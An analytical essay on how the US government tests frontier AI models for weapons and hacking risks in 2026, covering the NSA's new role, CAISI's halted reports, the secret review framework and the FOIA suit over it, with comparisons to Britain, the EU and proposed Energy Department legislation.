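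In June 2026, Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The public text covers how agencies should buy, secure and check AI for their own use. It doesn't assign anyone to test models for nuclear, biological or chemical misuse, though a classified annex, due within 90 days, may do so. In a fact sheet, the White House called the old memorandum outdated and complained that it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". This objection has little to do with weapons testing, so the change is only weak evidence that officials had come to think such tests were unnecessary.

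The Energy Department still leads the government's testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. Its position depends more on the Atomic Energy Act, under which it controls most access to Restricted Data, than on any memorandum. A president who wanted a civilian institute to test whether models can help design nuclear weapons would need the department's cooperation.

### An order about hacking

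Three days before replacing the memorandum, Trump signed the executive order that gave the NSA its new role. The order does not mention biology, chemistry or nuclear weapons, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but outstanding at virology would not count as a covered frontier model.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to build the tests and determine the threshold. The NSA's director makes the determination, but the wording leaves it slightly unclear whether that means setting the threshold or only deciding which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists memo assumes that the director does both. The three agencies must consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, whose institute was central to Biden's arrangement.

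Developers who take part give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it early so that they can strengthen their defences. The order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence, but Breaking Defense pointed out that developers cannot opt out of having the NSA assess their models. The NSA would probably need a developer's help to test an unreleased model properly, so compulsory assessment matters most once a model is on sale.

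The government may be stricter in practice. VandeHei reported in December that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article names no sources or models. If it is right, the government has something like a licensing system with secret tests and decisions.

There are at least three possible reasons for leaving biology out: officials may have thought open testing was good enough, put biology in a classified document, or simply been reacting to events. The third seems most likely, because the order came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and the thousands of zero-days it had found. Civilian testing of biological risks was also already under way. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that Google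 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to let CAISI test their models before release.

### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came as concern grew that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

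So officials let CAISI keep testing models but stopped its reports. If they had thought a civilian body couldn't test models properly, it would have made more sense to stop the tests. Some officials also believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, which suggests a dispute over who should do the work as well as a judgment about secrecy.

Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking for CAISI's work to continue alongside the NSA's (Budd, 2026). The letter's main example is CAISI's reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described security weaknesses that American businesses would want to know about before using the models.

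Keeping test results secret does little good when anyone can download the model. Attackers can test DeepSeek's models themselves, for example, so withholding a report on them mostly keeps information from businesses. The case for publishing is weaker for an unreleased American model, because a report that it was unusually good at breaking into power stations would show foreign spies which model to steal.

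### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline. But it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies at a White House meeting then agreed to the arrangement, Fortune reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework itself was not.

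Only some companies therefore know the rules. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that groups on both the left and the right wanted the document published. Large developers can plan their releases around the review because they have read about it, while small developers have to guess what it involves.

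*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would leave out models that people can download. The exemption is hard to explain by danger alone, since developers have the least control over these models. Officials may have thought the models were too far behind to matter yet, or wanted to protect cheap American alternatives to Chinese ones. Neither reason has much to do with whether testing requires classified knowledge.

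Defense One reported in August that the NSA wants access to all the models. Part of the reason is that it wants to use them. Trump's June memorandum calls for making the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". An agency that wants every model for its own work would ask for access even if its secrets added nothing to the tests.

### The fight over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's reasons. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get access, without legislation or oversight from Congress. It also points out that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before.

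The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list that came with the letter.

| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberation |
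| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law and confidential business information |

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. If the framework was unclassified in early August, as Constantin reported, the government needs to explain why the exemption applies. Parts of the document may have been classified all along. Officials can also classify a document after someone requests it, but under the main order on classification, a senior official must take part in or direct the decision, and the document must meet the usual standards. The order also forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

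The letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and the government maintained that it could not separate out any part of the framework for release. The warning may be true of some sentences, but it is harder to believe of every sentence in seven pages that several companies have seen. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November, so they remain one side's claims in a lawsuit.

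### What the secrecy protects

Testers need only some of what the government is withholding.

| Withheld | Does a tester need it? | Best reason for hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Yes | Developers could train models on them, and some may draw on secret flaws or methods |
| The threshold | Only to turn a score into a verdict | A developer could aim just below it |
| The framework | Only for practical terms, such as how access works | Unclear from outside |
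| Names of trusted partners | No | The names come from customer lists, and thieves might target the partners |
| CAISI's reports | No, since CAISI has already run the tests | Attackers could learn which model to steal or use |

Only the first row is direct evidence that the tests depend on secret knowledge, and even that is ambiguous. Testers who want to reuse a task have to keep it off the internet, even if it contains only public facts. Private companies do this without classifying their tasks. An outsider who learns that a benchmark is classified therefore can't tell whether it contains the NSA's knowledge or only questions that the NSA wants to use again.

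The AI companies' work on encryption shows that a result can be more sensitive than anything the testers knew beforehand. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause the work and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it. The government kept the matter quiet for months, then published a warning and guidance on replacing the affected encryption.

Temporary secrecy made sense because a warning without a remedy would mainly have helped attackers. But that reason doesn't justify withholding the framework's procedures, because installing an update doesn't make them safe to publish.

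The government could publish some of this without revealing any test tasks. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. A hospital or power company could then see whether it might qualify.

### Proposals for the Energy Department

Some members of Congress would rather give the tests to the Energy Department. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, the department would offer standardised and classified tests, and developers of the most powerful models would have to take part before releasing them. Developers who didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day.

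The sponsors' main stated reason is that Congress needs evidence from testing rather than speculation or companies' own claims. This argument for independent testing could equally support a civilian institute. The bill also covers much more than weapons, including loss of control over AI systems and damage to civil liberties and labour markets. Restricted Data wouldn't help measure most of these risks.

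An earlier bill, the Department of Energy AI Act of July 2024, included a programme to evaluate the security risks of AI, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Its sponsors, Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, made the case for the department by emphasising the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and scientific staff. These are good reasons to use the laboratories, but they have more to do with resources than with secrets.

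In April 2024 another group of senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published a plan to guard against AI-assisted biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks. They listed several bodies that could provide the oversight, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. In December they and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that would give the job to Commerce. They were worried about the same threats as people who want the weapons laboratories in charge, but evidently thought a civilian department could oversee the work if others supplied the specialist knowledge.

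### Britain and the European Union

Britain has kept a civilian body, UK AISI, in charge of these tests, even though its government said in 2023 that they required very sensitive knowledge. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025 to emphasise security, it said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. It also announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI. The National Cyber Security Centre later helped review the institute's hardest simulated network.

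The institute keeps its test tasks more secret than its results. In May 2024 it reported how five models had done on more than 600 questions about chemistry and biology, but did not publish the questions or name the models. It said some models had done roughly as well as people with doctorates. The institute now names the models in its hacking reports and describes its own mistakes.

This is fairly strong evidence that a government can combine agency advice with public results, though it is weaker for nuclear weapons, on which Britain's institute has published far less. British agencies may also run secret tests of their own. The institute's budget also matters, since it is far bigger than CAISI's.

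The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has no intelligence service of its own. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which can withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. France, the only member with nuclear weapons, therefore does not have to share anything about their design.

The office nevertheless has legal powers that its American and British counterparts lack. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it and appoint independent experts to help. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply, and the code requires them to assess chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking risks. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help, with separate contracts for weapons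 risks and for hacking.

Buying expertise this way should work reasonably well for hacking and for much of biology, where private testers have already done good work. For nuclear risks, the Commission can draw on its own inspectors, who check that civilian nuclear material in the EU stays in civilian use. They know a lot about guarding and accounting for material, which matters most for stopping terrorist groups. But the office would have trouble checking whether a model's weapon design was right. If a French agency warned it about a model, it might have to accept the conclusion without seeing the reasons.

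### What official choices cannot prove

EU legislators could not have given the job to a European NSA because there isn't one, so the European arrangement doesn't show that they thought testing could be done without secrets. Similarly, the American choice of the NSA over CAISI partly reflects the fact that the NSA is a large agency and CAISI a small institute. The administration could have paid for more staff at CAISI, but that would have taken longer than the 60 days the order allowed.

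Politics also affected the American choice. Before Trump signed the order, Nextgov/FCW described a White House divided between people who wanted stronger safeguards and people who wanted to leave companies alone. Voluntary tests by a security agency gave each side part of what it wanted. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a broader shift in which decisions about access to AI models move out of open politics. Once officials define a question as one of national security, they tend to give it to a security agency, whether or not that agency can answer it.

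A rough calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose officials would classify a test 90% of the time if testers really needed secrets, and 60% of the time if they didn't, because of habit, rivalry or a wish to hide the results. Someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely then learns what officials decided:

chance that testers need secrets if officials classify the test = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

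chance that testers need secrets if officials leave it open = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%

When officials classify a test, outsiders should therefore change their minds only slightly. A decision to leave a test open is more informative, because security officials have few reasons to give up control of something they think depends on their secrets. The strongest evidence of this kind is from 2024, when the Biden administration consulted agencies that knew what was in the classified files and then put a civilian institute in charge of open biological testing. Trump's silence on biology in 2026 is much weaker evidence, since he may not have made a decision about it.

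Choices that last through a change of government are also more informative, because they are less likely to reflect one president's preferences. Biden and Trump disagreed about who should lead the tests for hacking, but the Energy Department led the nuclear ones under both. However, both presidents inherited the same Atomic Energy Act, so they did not independently judge that nuclear testing requires classified information.
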